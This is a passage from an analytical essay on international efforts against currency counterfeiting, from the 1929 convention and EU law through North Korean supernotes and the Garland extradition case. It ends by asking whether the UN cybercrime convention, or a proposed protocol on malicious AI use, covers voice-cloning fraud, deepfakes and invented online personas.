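*Directive 2014/62/EU* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2014) prescribes a level of punishment, which the Geneva delegates would not do. Member states must set the maximum sentence at no less than eight years for making forged money and no less than five for passing, importing or obtaining it. A judge must be able to impose eight years for making forged money but may impose much less. A state may let someone like the baker off with a fine if she takes a forged note in good faith and then passes it on knowing it is forged. Most member states have since put these maximums into their own law correctly, according to a Commission report that the European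 Parliament summarises.

The ECB had also wanted real minimum sentences. National experts objected that these would be disproportionate in minor cases and would force changes to their criminal codes. The Commission's impact assessment sided with the ECB, partly because between 2002 and 2011 police had closed 343 illegal print shops in four countries with no minimum sentence or only a fine, compared with 179 in eleven countries with a minimum of more than six months. The Commission took this as a sign that lenient countries attract forgers, although it acknowledged that the quality of policing also matters.

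The inference is weak. A closed print shop is evidence of good policing as much as of crime, and the French police alone were closing 30 to 40 a year, which would account for nearly all of the 343. The most productive forgers were in Italy, one of the eleven strict countries, where ten sources within 50 kilometres of Naples had made 70% of the forged euros recovered from circulation. The eight-year rule goes back to an EU law of 2000, and the European Commission conceded that the number of counterfeits had not fallen considerably under it.

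The directive's rules on jurisdiction probably add more to the 1929 convention. A euro country must be able to try someone for forging euros abroad if the suspect is on its territory and it does not extradite them, or if the forged notes are found there. If the charge is making forged notes, the country may not require that the act was also a crime where it took place. Together these rules close most of the gaps that the Geneva delegates left in order to reach agreement.

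Inside the Union, the European Arrest Warrant has also replaced ordinary extradition. Between 2005 and 2009, courts issued 54,689 of these warrants for all crimes and executed 11,630, but the Commission had no separate figures for counterfeiting. The warrant and the directive both depend on EU membership, so a worldwide treaty could not simply copy them. The directive makes companies liable for forgery but exempts states and public bodies exercising state authority.

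### Fourteen forgeries per million notes

Central banks withdrew about 444,000 forged euro notes from circulation in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine notes, one of the lowest rates since the euro's launch, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). The bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes continues to be low in 2024* (2025) reported 554,000 forgeries for 2024, or 18 per million. The rate had risen from 12 per million in 2021 to 13 in 2022 and 16 in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes detected remains very low* (2024).

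The ECB publishes its yearly count in the following January or February, so the newest figures are national ones. In Germany, the Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* reports 30,007 forged notes for the first half of 2026, 4.3% fewer than in the previous six months. The number of forged €100 notes rose by 61%, while forgeries of every other denomination fell. Many of the fakes are crude, and people accept even some marked "movie money" or "prop copy".

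Of the forgeries found in 2025, 96.8% turned up in euro countries, 2.2% elsewhere in the EU and 1.0% in the rest of the world. These percentages describe where people spent the notes, but some of the presses are much further away. Police closed five important print shops in Colombia and Peru around 2010, and the European Central Bank (2025) mentioned current hotspots in Türkiye and China. Türkiye has belonged to the 1929 convention since 1937, but China is not a party.

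All these rates include only detected fakes. Few good forgeries probably escape detection for long, because most spent notes eventually pass through a bank's sorting machine. The rates also leave out forgeries that never reach a shop. Mitchell (2026), in *Surge in Australian Counterfeits from Asia*, reports that Australian border officers seized 57 packages of fake notes in the first six weeks of 2026, none of which will appear in the country's official rate.

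### Notes that people can check and machines won't copy

Much of the protection is in the note itself. The ECB tells the public to feel the special print, look at the note against the light to see the watermark and security thread, and tilt it to see the hologram and the colours change. The check takes a few seconds and requires no device or permit. Most fakes would fail it because they have no security features or only very poor imitations. For businesses, the ECB tests note-handling machines and publishes a list of those that reliably catch forgeries.

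The ECB has to keep changing the design of euro notes because forgers learn to copy it. When the Frankfurt laboratory finds a new technique in a forgery, the bank's designers look for a way to counter it. In 2013 the bank began replacing the original 2002 notes with a second series, and it is now preparing a third.

The other half of the technical defence is in copiers, printers and software. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), a short note by a Cambridge computer scientist, describes how a colour photocopier recognises money. The copier searches the page for a pattern of five circles, each about a millimetre wide and usually yellow, which central banks had worked into many newer notes. If it finds the pattern, it won't print the page.

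Preventing forgery on home computers required a further measure. The central bank governors of the G10, a group of eleven rich countries, had set up a study group on colour copiers in the early 1990s. In May 2000 they authorised work on a system against computer forgery, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which runs the system. The trade publication Currency News reports that the system, introduced in 2004, uses a digital watermark from the company Digimarc, hidden in the note's artwork. When a user tries to scan or edit a protected note, the program stops and displays a warning.

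The method is secret, but Murdoch (2006), in *Software detection of banknote images*, worked out part of it by feeding cropped and altered pictures of notes to programs such as Adobe Photoshop. Some small changes to the image defeated the detector, so a determined forger could get past it. The system is more of an obstacle to casual forgers with office scanners, the people the central banks were worried about.

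None of this was done under a treaty, and apparently no law compelled the manufacturers to take part. The US Federal Reserve was still "soliciting the support" of the industry in 2004, according to a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the leading hardware and software makers as having joined voluntarily, and mention legislation, procurement preferences and import restrictions only as measures that a number of countries are considering.

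The central banks asked for very little. They controlled the original, so they could put the mark on every genuine note and ask a fairly small number of firms to make their products detect it. Those firms lost almost no honest business, since hardly any customer has a legitimate need to print a convincing €50 note, and the group's engineers kept the check from slowing the products down.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *About CBCDG* lists 36 central banks and note printers as members. They include those of the United States and Japan, both outside the 1929 convention, but not those of China, India or Russia. A scanner sold in a country outside the group may still contain the detector, because manufacturers sell much the same machine everywhere.

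### How much of this is the treaty's doing?

The euro's history provides little evidence that the treaty suppressed counterfeiting, because the counterfeiting rate changed while the treaty stayed the same. In the second half of 2011, a bad period, the authorities withdrew 310,000 forged notes while about 14.6 billion genuine ones were in circulation. That is an annual rate of roughly 42 per million, three times the rate in 2025.

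The improvement is also smaller than it looks. The 2025 figures imply about 32 billion genuine notes, more than twice as many as in 2012, while the number of forgeries fell by less than 30%. So most of the drop in the rate comes from the growth in genuine notes, many of which are probably kept in drawers and safes. Better designs, stricter checks at banks and police raids all came in the same years, so the totals don't show what effect each had.

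Australia is a better test because it joined the convention only in January 1982, according to the Treaty Database's *Protocol to the International Convention for the Suppression of Counterfeiting Currency*. In 1921 it had hundreds of forgeries per million £1 and £5 notes. In late 1966 a gang circulated fake $10 notes, within a year of the release of a new series that experts had thought very hard to forge. The police estimated the rate at several thousand forgeries per million notes. That estimate was too high, since only about an eighth of the supposed $1 million in fakes had turned up by 1974, but the forgery was still large.

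The Australian government responded in 1967 by assigning federal police to counterfeiting full time. The Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, offered rewards and paid for the research that led to plastic banknotes. By the early 2000s the counterfeiting rate was between five and ten per million. Finlay and Francis give no rates for the years just before and after 1982, so the convention may have helped a little. But the main reforms began some fourteen years before Australia joined it.

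The rate then climbed to 26 or 27 per million in 2015, while the convention was fully in force, before falling to about 15 in 2018 and about 10 in 2019. The retail news site Inside Retail reports that the Reserve Bank of Australia credited much of the decline up to 2018 to police operations against several large sources. For the later years, the bank's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2022) cites the pandemic lockdowns and a new series of notes, which the bank completed in 2020.

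Police work also had a visible effect in Europe when it broke up distribution networks. The Commission found that these operations showed in the counterfeiting statistics straight away, whereas closing a print shop made no noticeable difference, probably because the gang soon had another press running. Replacing a press is easier than finding a few dozen more people who can be trusted to pass bad notes in shops.

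The decline of cash, which would reduce counterfeiting without anyone's efforts, seems to explain only part of the change in counterfeiting. Cash made up a third of payments at Australian checkouts in 2019 and only 13% in 2022, according to Johnson in *Reserve Bank of Australia report reveals a third of Aussies would face*. Yet the counterfeiting rate had already fallen to about 10 per million before the pandemic, and it was still 9 in 2021. Australians were also already switching from cash to cards while forgeries were rising towards their peak. In the euro area, the pandemic seems to explain the exceptionally low counts just after it, and the return of shoppers seems to explain some of the increase up to 2024, but neither can explain the 20% fall in 2025.

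A country can act against counterfeiters across borders without ratifying the treaty, as the United States has done. It founded the Secret Service in 1865 to fight counterfeiting, and it arranges extradition through treaties with individual countries. In 2006 the Secret Service, the Australian federal police and the Colombian authorities broke up a workshop in Colombia that had begun printing Australian notes on plastic and had enough material for up to A$5 million. In March 2014 the Secret Service joined Europol and the Spanish and Colombian police in raids on seven premises in Bogotá, where they arrested six people and seized forged euros, dollars and pesos worth more than €1.6 million.

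It is hard to say whether the American approach works as well as the European one. Amago, Ereña and Hernández (2024) found in *Information on banknote counterfeiting published by central banks and issuing authorities* that the Federal Reserve's annual reports contain no counterfeiting data and that the Secret Service publishes only a very brief overview. Worldwide, only 38.8% of note issuers publish national figures.

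The United States also doesn't show what happens without the treaty. Colombia ratified the convention in 1932, so it has to protect the dollar as well as the peso. The United States therefore gets part of the convention's protection without being a member, as Australia did until 1982. When foreign police bring a case to a member country, forging their currency is already a serious crime there, and there is an office to handle it. This may be the treaty's most important contribution, and it wouldn't show up in a comparison of members with non-members. The raids in Colombia still needed a government that wanted the press shut down, which Colombia's did.

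## North Korean supernotes: when a state is the forger

According to the United States, the North Korean government printed some of the most convincing forged dollars ever made. A cash handler at the Philippine central bank noticed the first of them, a $100 note, in 1989, and the US Secret Service came to call them "supernotes". In *Statement of Michael Merritt*, Merritt (2006) told a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the Secret Service that the forgers used the same printing methods as the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing. Their paper had the right coloured fibres, a security thread and a watermark. The notes often went unnoticed until they reached the Federal Reserve. When the United States redesigned its notes, the forgers updated theirs and corrected the small flaws that banks had used to recognise earlier versions.

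By April 2006 the Secret Service had seized about $50 million in supernotes worldwide, or roughly $2.8 million a year. By comparison, it seized $113 million in forged dollars of all kinds in fiscal 2005 alone, and more than $380 million in Colombian forgeries during the years of the supernote investigation. About $750 billion in genuine US currency was in circulation, and Merritt concluded that the supernotes were unlikely to harm the American economy. They could do more damage in smaller markets. In Taiwan in 2004 and Peru in 2005, the discovery of a few small caches led many banks and shops to refuse all $100 notes.

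North Korea's income from the notes is much harder to estimate. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency* gives a figure of $15 million to $25 million a year. But forgers sell their notes at a discount. American prosecutors described one sale in which a buyer paid $30,000 for notes with a face value of $80,000, and a South Korean reporter found the best supernotes selling for $60 to $70 each in a Chinese border town. At those prices, earning even $15 million a year would require selling new forgeries with a face value of $21 million to $40 million, while the Secret Service was seizing less than $3 million a year. Either nearly all the notes escaped detection or the estimate is too high. South Korean intelligence also gave a figure of $15 million a year in 1998, but it seems to have meant the notes' face value.

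### Who printed them?

Merritt told the senators that the Secret Service had "definitive connections" between the notes and North Korea. The public evidence is strongest for North Korea's role in distributing them. In 1994, police in Macau arrested North Korean trading executives with diplomatic passports for depositing $250,000 in forged notes at a local bank. Police in Europe and Asia caught numerous other North Korean officials passing supernotes during the 1990s, and according to Merritt all of them escaped prosecution because of their diplomatic status. Passing forged money is itself a crime under the 1929 convention, so prosecutors would not have needed to prove who printed the notes. But the convention did not help against people with diplomatic status, whom the host country could expel but not try.

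There is less public evidence about the printing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American government treated its evidence as intelligence and did not disclose it. Defectors described a state counterfeiting operation, but nobody had corroborated their accounts. South Korea's intelligence service reportedly told members of parliament in 2006 that it had no evidence of production after 1998, although the United States attributed some later notes to North Korea. Sceptics doubted that such a poor country could afford the equipment and keep up with each new design. One concluded that the supernotes were an illegal printing of the genuine note. The argument for state involvement is that manufacturers generally sell the necessary presses only to governments, and that a large private counterfeiting business would have been hard to hide from the North Korean state.

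North Korea denied the accusation. In February 2006 its foreign ministry said that there was no evidence of North Korean counterfeiting and that the country punished such crimes severely. South Korea, which was then trying to improve relations with the North, reportedly asked Washington to treat the forgeries as the work of individual North Korean firms. The Americans refused, although France had made a similar concession to Hungary in 1926.

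### The attempt to extradite Seán Garland

Distributors without diplomatic passports were easier to arrest. In August 2005 American agents ended two undercover operations against smugglers of supernotes, drugs and fake cigarettes. They lured some suspects to Atlantic City with invitations to a sham wedding on a yacht. The Department of Justice's *Federal Racketeering Indictments Target International Smuggling, Counterfeit Currency Operation* (2005) announced 59 arrests and charges against 87 people.

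The best-known suspect was Seán Garland, an Irish citizen who led the Workers' Party, a small Marxist party, and had once been a senior member of the Irish Republican Army. American prosecutors accused him of running a network from Ireland that obtained supernotes from North Koreans and sold them across Europe. In the indictment, quoted by RFE/RL, they alleged that some of the notes were made "under auspices of the government" of North Korea. Garland denied the charges.

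Police in several countries had helped build the case. According to an American affidavit described by VICE News, Russian officers watched Garland in Moscow in June 1999 at the Secret Service's request. They saw him and his wife get into a car registered to the North Korean embassy, and the couple stayed at the embassy for about two hours. A year later the Russians recovered $66,900 in forged notes from a luggage compartment at a Moscow railway station. In 2002 a British court jailed three men from the same alleged network for between four and nine years.

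Irish law also covered the crime. Ireland had joined the convention in 1934, and a 1942 statute placed foreign banknotes under the same forgery law as Irish ones. When Britain asked Ireland to hand over Christopher Corcoran, whom the Americans described as Garland's go-between, the dual criminality rule required that the alleged conduct also be a crime under Irish law. In *Corcoran v. Deputy Commissioner Fitzgerald*, Peart (2005), a High Court judge in Dublin, relied on the 1942 statute. He had no doubt that the conduct would have been a crime in Ireland, and he refused to release Corcoran.

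Police in Northern Ireland, which is part of the United Kingdom, arrested Garland on behalf of the United States in October 2005, when he came to Belfast for a party conference. He got bail and fled to the Republic of Ireland, where police arrested him again in January 2009. Three years later, Mr Justice John Edwards of the High Court explained why he would not extradite him.

Edwards refused to extradite Garland under section 15 of Ireland's Extradition Act of 1965. The original wording, published by the Irish Statute Book, prohibited extradition for any offence that Irish law treated as committed in Ireland. Edwards found that this covered Garland's alleged offence. Garland had lived in Ireland throughout, and the Americans accused him of leading the conspiracy and raising money for the Official IRA, which was illegal there. According to The Irish Times' *Extradition application refused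 but judge refers case to DPP*, Edwards thought it would be wrong to treat these acts as merely incidental to crimes abroad. He also argued that the common law had to adapt to transnational fraud, so Irish courts should be able to try a conspiracy formed in Ireland to do harm mainly in another country if it could also damage Irish interests.

The defence had made three other main arguments, but The Irish Times' *Garland ruling may make extradition more difficult* reported that Edwards decided only this one. Garland therefore won because the alleged conduct was a crime in Ireland and, in the judge's view, had taken place there, not because he was Irish or because the court considered the crime political. Corcoran's case had come under a separate part of the Act and did not involve section 15.

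Under the extradite-or-prosecute scheme, the refusal should have led to an Irish prosecution, but that step failed. Edwards referred the case to the Director of Public Prosecutions, who decides whether to bring serious criminal charges in Ireland. More than six years after the arrest in Belfast, however, the Irish police had never investigated the events. They would have had to start with evidence scattered across several countries and a 77-year-old suspect who had cancer, diabetes and a heart condition. The state did not appeal against the ruling. When VICE News asked about the case four years later, the prosecutor's office would not comment. *Former Workers’ Party president Seán Garland dies*, the Irish Times report of his death at 84, mentions no Irish trial.

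The United States had little basis for complaint under the convention. Its special rules on prosecution after a refusal to extradite apply to people who committed their crimes abroad, and the Irish court had just treated this crime as committed in Ireland. Ireland still had a general duty to ensure that forgers did not go unpunished, but the convention set no deadline for an investigation and left the decision to charge to each country's prosecutors. In any case, the United States was not a party to the convention and could not bring a claim under it.

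Ireland soon changed its rule. The new section 15, in force since 24 July 2012 according to the Law Reform Commission's *Extradition Act 1965*, prohibits extradition only while Irish prosecutors are considering or pursuing a case. If they decide against a prosecution, the justice minister may refuse extradition but doesn't have to. In a later High Court judgment, *Marques -v- The Minister for Justice and Equality*, Donnelly (2017) explains that this removed the blanket ban on extraditing people for crimes committed in Ireland. A suspect in Garland's position can no longer avoid an American trial merely by showing that Ireland could have tried the case.

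Ireland's Supreme Court also came to read the old rule narrowly. In 2017 it ruled against Patrick Lee, whom the United States wanted for 51 alleged fraud-related offences. Lee had argued that Ireland could prosecute him for conspiracy even if he had acted in America. The judges held that this did not mean Irish law regarded the offences as committed in Ireland, according to Irish Legal News' *Man accused of fraud in the United States loses extradition challenge*. Garland, who had allegedly run his network from home, had a better claim to the old protection than Lee did.

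Convicting Garland would have removed one distributor. Any North Korean officials who supplied him would have stayed in Pyongyang or behind their diplomatic passports.

### A bank in Macau

In September 2005, a few weeks before Garland's arrest, the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small family-owned bank in the Chinese territory of Macau, a "primary money laundering concern" under the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law of 2001. It accused senior staff of accepting large cash deposits, including forged dollars, from North Korean officials and agreeing to put the money into circulation. The Treasury also moved to stop American banks from holding accounts for Banco Delta Asia. Without such accounts, a foreign bank has great difficulty making dollar payments.

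Customers rushed to withdraw their money. The Macau government took over the bank and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, reportedly including those of nine banks and 23 trading companies. Banks in China, Japan, Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore then made business harder for their North Korean customers because they feared American action too. Some legitimate North Korean trade suffered as a result.

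The Treasury achieved this without convicting anyone. The bank denied the accusations, and the evidence that became public was mixed. A confidential Ernst & Young audit ordered by Macau's regulators reportedly found no sign that the bank had knowingly laundered forged dollars for North Korea, but South Korean diplomats said a three-month Chinese investigation had confirmed the American suspicions. A criminal court would have had to resolve this conflict before punishing the bank, but the Treasury could act first, and other banks did most of the enforcement.

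North Korea gave the frozen money as its reason for boycotting the six-party talks, in which the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea were trying to end its nuclear weapons programme. At a meeting in New York in March 2006, a North Korean official proposed a joint task force on counterfeiting and asked for technical help recognising forged notes. The American ambassador in Seoul said Washington wanted proof that North Korea had destroyed its counterfeiting tools.

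North Korea returned to the talks in December 2006 but would not officially discuss denuclearisation until the United States lifted the financial sanctions. The Americans had insisted that counterfeiting and the nuclear programme were separate issues, but in February 2007 they gave way and promised to settle the dispute over the bank as part of a new nuclear agreement. Several attempts to return the money failed before the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed the $25 million to a bank in Russia that June. North Korea promised at the time to punish the counterfeiters and destroy their equipment, although it had previously denied having any. South Korean press reports in 2009 claimed that it had continued to print supernotes after 2007.

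The sanctions put far more pressure on North Korea than the Garland case did, but the United States gave up that pressure once it needed something more important. This was probably sensible, since nuclear weapons are more dangerous than a few million forged dollars. One observer had asked why the Americans were chasing North Korea's "loose change" while it was making plutonium. The Congressional Research Service worried that foreign banks may be less willing to drop profitable customers in future cases if they think Washington could change its mind. Few other governments could attempt such a measure, because it works only if banks around the world can't do without access to the country's currency.

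### Why the supernotes became rare

New discoveries soon became uncommon. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a scholar who tracks the notes, told VICE News that supernotes had appeared twice more in 2006, once in 2008 and twice in 2009. By early 2016 nobody had publicly reported another discovery.

Greitens thought it very possible that the American operations had made counterfeiting too risky and expensive for North Korea. Bob Hamer, a former FBI agent who had worked undercover in one of them, suggested that the North Koreans had lost their distribution network and found something easier to fake. His explanation fits the European experience with forged euros, where breaking up a distribution network quickly reduced the number of fakes but closing a print shop did not.

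Hamer also credited the new $100 note, which the United States introduced in 2013 with a woven ribbon that gives a three-dimensional effect and a bell that changes colour. The note may have discouraged a return to forgery, but it can't have caused a decline that had begun years earlier. The death of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-il in 2011, which some analysts connected with the disappearance of the notes, also came too late to have caused the decline. The arrests and financial sanctions of 2005 and 2006 fit the timing better.

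Even so, nobody outside North Korea knows whether it stopped printing supernotes. Greitens pointed out that the notes might have become too good to detect, or that officials might be keeping discoveries quiet to protect confidence in the dollar. Sung-Yoon Lee of Tufts University suspected that North Korea had merely reduced production and become better at hiding it.

The American successes depended on other governments. Neither the United States nor North Korea belonged to the convention, but Russia and Britain did, and their police pursued the network. The Secret Service also went beyond the treaty. In April 2005 it used an Interpol "Orange Alert", sent to all member countries, to ask printing firms not to sell sensitive equipment and supplies to North Korea. Compliance was voluntary, as it was for the makers of photocopiers that block the copying of banknotes.

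### Does the convention forbid states to forge?

A 2007 memo by the staff of Ed Royce, an American congressman, called North Korea the first country to counterfeit another state's currency since Hitler's Germany. During the Second World War, in Operation Bernhard, the SS forced prisoners in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp to forge Bank of England notes. Germany had ratified the counterfeiting convention in October 1933, eight months after Hitler came to power. Britain had not yet ratified it, so it could not have brought a claim under the treaty even in peacetime.

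The convention does not expressly forbid states to forge money themselves, but a lawyer could argue that it does so implicitly. The International Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia over the Genocide Convention. That treaty requires states to prevent and punish genocide, and the court held that they must therefore not commit it. But in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, the court held that a treaty against financing terrorism does not cover financing by a state itself. Parties to that treaty must still act against any person who finances terrorism, including an official.

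The second ruling is probably the better guide, because the treaty on terrorist financing is a suppression convention like the one on counterfeiting. On this reading, Germany did not break the counterfeiting convention by forging sterling, but by failing to punish the SS officers who ran the operation. The distinction has little practical value, because the only government with custody of the forgers is the one that ordered the forgery.

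The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in *The Law of Nations* (1758) that a nation wrongs another if it counterfeits the other's money or protects people who do. The US Supreme Court relied on him in *United States v. Arjona* (1887), when it held that nations owe one another a duty to punish forgers of foreign money. If Vattel was right, general international law prohibits states from forging each other's money even if they have signed no treaty, and North Korea was bound by that rule. The Congressional Research Service similarly described state counterfeiting as a violation of accepted international norms that is generally considered economic warfare. It is less clear that the prohibition applies between countries at war, since they may lawfully do each other much greater economic harm.

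A claim against North Korea under this general rule would have needed a court, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States would also have had to prove in public that the North Korean state was responsible, which would have meant disclosing the intelligence it had kept secret. Governments now face a similar difficulty in proving that a state is responsible for anonymous online operations.

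## The UN cybercrime convention and the proposed offence of malicious AI use

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, or Hanoi Convention, is a newer model for a treaty against AI impersonation than the 1929 counterfeiting convention. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Like the 1929 treaty, it is a suppression convention with its own list of crimes. It is not yet in force, but governments are already arguing about a protocol (an additional treaty) that could create an offence of malicious AI use.

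Whether they need one depends on what the existing text covers. Two earlier examples make a good test. In the first, a woman clones voices in country A, defrauds pensioners in B and moves to C. In the second, the same woman uses four hundred invented citizens of B to argue against its government, and never asks anyone for money.

### Fraud, forgery and intimate images

Article 13 clearly covers the voice fraud. The final text, which appears in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025), requires states to punish anyone who intentionally causes "a loss of property to another person" by certain means, including "any deception as to factual circumstances" through a computer system. The deception must make the victim do something they would not otherwise have done, and the offender must intend a dishonest gain.

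If a caller uses AI to imitate a pensioner's daughter, and he sends money because he believes he is talking to her, the caller commits an offence under Article 13 if she means to keep the money. The prosecutor doesn't have to show how she made the voice, and the article would apply in the same way if she had paid an actress to imitate the daughter over the internet. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) makes the general point that the convention's wording is technologically neutral, so the use of AI does not turn an act into a new kind of crime. However, Article 13 does not cover the harm to the daughter, because she has lost control of her voice but no property.

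Article 12, on forgery, covers people who create "inauthentic data" and intend others to treat it as authentic "for legal purposes". A fake passport scan used to open a bank account clearly fits. A cloned voice instructing a bank to make a transfer probably fits too, since the instruction has legal effect. A cloned voice that frightens a father into sending cash is more doubtful, but the fraud article already covers it.

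Article 16, on intimate images, probably doesn't cover sexual deepfakes. It defines an intimate image as a "visual recording of a person" that was "private at the time of the recording". The definition adds that the recording may be "made by any means", which helps a prosecutor a little, but software that generates a naked picture of a real woman records nothing, and there was no private moment to record. The convention leaves states free to punish sexual deepfakes, but a state that copies the treaty's definition into its own code may have no matching crime when another country asks for help. Children have better protection because Article 14 extends to material that "represents" a person under 18 in simulated sexual activity, though states may limit the offence to images of an existing person.

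The Hanoi Convention treats tools more narrowly than the 1929 treaty, which covered the forger's equipment. Article 11 covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computer systems, intercepting data or disrupting either, but not tools for fraud or forgery. Someone who sells a voice-cloning kit to swindlers therefore commits an offence under the convention only by intentionally taking part in their frauds. This protects developers of ordinary speech software, but also people who tailor a product to criminals and avoid asking what their customers do with it.

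### Server logs and suspects

State B's police need the server logs in state A before the hosting company deletes them. Each party must have a contact point available at any hour, through which B can ask A to preserve the data while B prepares a formal request. A must then keep the data for at least 60 days, and for this step "dual criminality shall not be required". The central offices under the 1929 counterfeiting convention had no comparable power, but they had less need of it because forged banknotes usually last longer than server logs.

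In other respects the contact points do less than a central office. They respond to requests about particular investigations, while a central office also circulates information without being asked. Article 47 tells states to exchange information about criminals' methods, including "the use of false identities", but only "where appropriate". This duty is about as binding as the clause that lets a central office share what it considers expedient.

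B needs mutual legal assistance to see the data. A may refuse if the conduct isn't a crime in A, or if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Neither ground is likely to apply to stolen pensions once A has put Article 13 into its own law.

Like the 1929 convention, the cybercrime convention adds its offences to every extradition treaty between the parties and lets C refuse extradition on grounds in its own law. A state that has no extradition treaty with B may use the convention as the legal basis for extradition. If C refuses "solely on the ground that the person is one of its nationals", and B asks for a prosecution, C must submit the case to its own prosecutors without undue delay.

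The word "solely" makes this duty much narrower than the one in the 1970 hijacking convention. In one respect it is even narrower than the duty in the 1929 counterfeiting convention, because a state that refuses to extradite a foreigner may give itself the power to prosecute him but has no duty to do so. The newer rule also would not have helped in Seán Garland's case, since the Irish court refused extradition for a reason other than his nationality.

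### A persona that takes no money

The four hundred invented citizens fall outside Article 13, because nobody in B has lost any property. A political party may be paying the woman, but it gets what it paid for. The forgery article doesn't apply either, because a social media post about taxes serves no legal purpose in the article's sense. It might apply if the personas signed an official petition or submitted comments that an authority had to consider. A creative prosecutor could also argue that opening accounts against a platform's rules is access to a computer system "without right", which Article 7 forbids, but states may limit that offence to people who get past security measures.

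The extradition rules apply only to the convention's own offences, so they don't cover the campaign. The evidence rules are broader and cover electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which the treaty defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If B punishes this kind of deception with up to five years in prison, it can ask A to preserve the logs even if A has no such law, unless A has made a reservation that allows it to refuse. But A can then decline to disclose the logs because dual criminality is missing, which would leave the evidence preserved but unavailable to B.

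The gap was deliberate. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* lists eleven offences in Russia's 2021 draft of the convention that negotiators dropped from the final text. One was creating and using digital information to mislead users. That offence would probably have covered the personas, but also much everyday lying online.

### Three ratifications out of forty

On 18 November 2026 the convention had 96 signatories, counting regional organisations, but only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified it (Antipov, 2026, *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН*). Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, still counted three ratifications on 4 December. Russia, which proposed the treaty, had not ratified it. In August, Meduza reported that the Russian government would send the convention to parliament by the end of the year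 and attach reservations, partly because it dislikes the word "cybercrime" in the title.

Governments have been much quicker to sign. According to Tennant, 72 signed at the ceremony in Hanoi. India, Kuwait, Norway and San Marino brought the total to 95 in September 2026, according to *Еще четыре государства подписали Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. The United States has not signed.

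The Hanoi Convention enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, whereas the 1929 treaty needed only five. About two-thirds of the EU's 27 members have signed the convention, but even if all of them ratified it, the total would be about 21. The EU's own ratification would not count in addition to those of its members.

A protocol faces a higher threshold. The treaty's governing body, the Conference of the States Parties, can't consider one for adoption until the convention has 60 parties. It must then try for consensus, and if that fails, it can adopt the protocol by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. Amending the convention itself would take longer, since no state can propose an amendment until five years after entry into force.

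Under these rules, states that oppose a broad protocol can help keep the convention below 60 parties by not ratifying it, but if it reaches 60 without them, they will have no vote on the protocol's text. Staying outside does little to protect a government from unwelcome obligations, because even a party that loses the vote is bound only if it joins the protocol. A government that stays outside also loses influence over what other states agree to do to one another's citizens.

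Governments haven't agreed on the conference's rules of procedure. A committee of UN member states met in Vienna in January 2026 to settle them but failed, mainly because members disagreed over whether campaigners, companies and academics could attend. According to Tennant, Western states, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted open access, while Russia and the African Group wanted strict vetting and limits on what observers could discuss. The African Group formally rejected the chair's last compromise, and the United States was absent. The Brazilian chair, Eduardo Paes Saboia, complained that cybercriminals were "cheering". Vietnam paid for some of the interpreters because the meeting was short of money.

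The next session runs from 18 to 29 January 2027 in Vienna, and another is due in New York in 2028. Tennant expected the protocol to wait until the committee had agreed on the rules. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission to the European Union’s call for evidence* urges the EU to insist that the rules come first. But Russian officials say substantive negotiations on new crimes will start in January.

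### The rival drafts

Russia kept asking for a longer list of offences until the convention was nearly finished. According to Just Security, the General Assembly agreed to start work on a protocol as a compromise, so that it could adopt the convention without the extra offences. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, quotes the mandate on its website, which is to address "additional criminal offences as appropriate".

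Russia submitted a full draft in June 2026. It covers terrorism, extremism, arms and drug trafficking, public disorder, inducement to suicide, misuse of personal data and the criminal use of AI. According to Anjum and Abdalla, it also has a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts that are committed through computer systems and cause substantial harm, and its investigative provisions extend to electronic surveillance and undercover work online. РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026) also lists the rehabilitation of Nazism and the justification of genocide. Negotiators rejected several of these offences when they appeared in the 2021 draft.

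Russian officials have described the AI offence in two importantly different ways. In November, Grigory Lukyantsev of the foreign ministry spoke of using AI "for unlawful purposes". Read literally, this covers only acts that are already illegal. It would make the use of AI in the voice fraud a second crime, but would not cover the personas in any country where they are lawful.

On 4 December his colleague Pyotr Ilyichev asked a UN crime commission to focus the January talks on criminal liability for the "malicious use of AI, including the creation of deepfakes", according to Lenta.ru's *Россия призвала ООН наказывать за дипфейки* (2026). This version could cover the personas, because malice doesn't require theft, but it depends entirely on who decides what is malicious. The delegates of 1929 tied "fraudulent" to illicit profit, which a court can look for in a bank account, whereas "malicious"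 has no comparable test. Ilyichev's wording also makes it a crime to create the deepfake, as Dennett would, rather than to pass it off as real, which was Harari's concern.

China's August 2026 proposal would criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. This offence fits undisclosed synthetic personas poorly. An invented pensioner who quotes the correct inflation rate and says that the government has failed spreads no false information, unless the invented identity itself counts. The offence might well also cover a real pensioner who uses a chatbot to write up a false rumour about the prime minister, if she knows it is false or a court finds that she does. The proposal could also make firms that provide advertising, technical support or payment services liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services.

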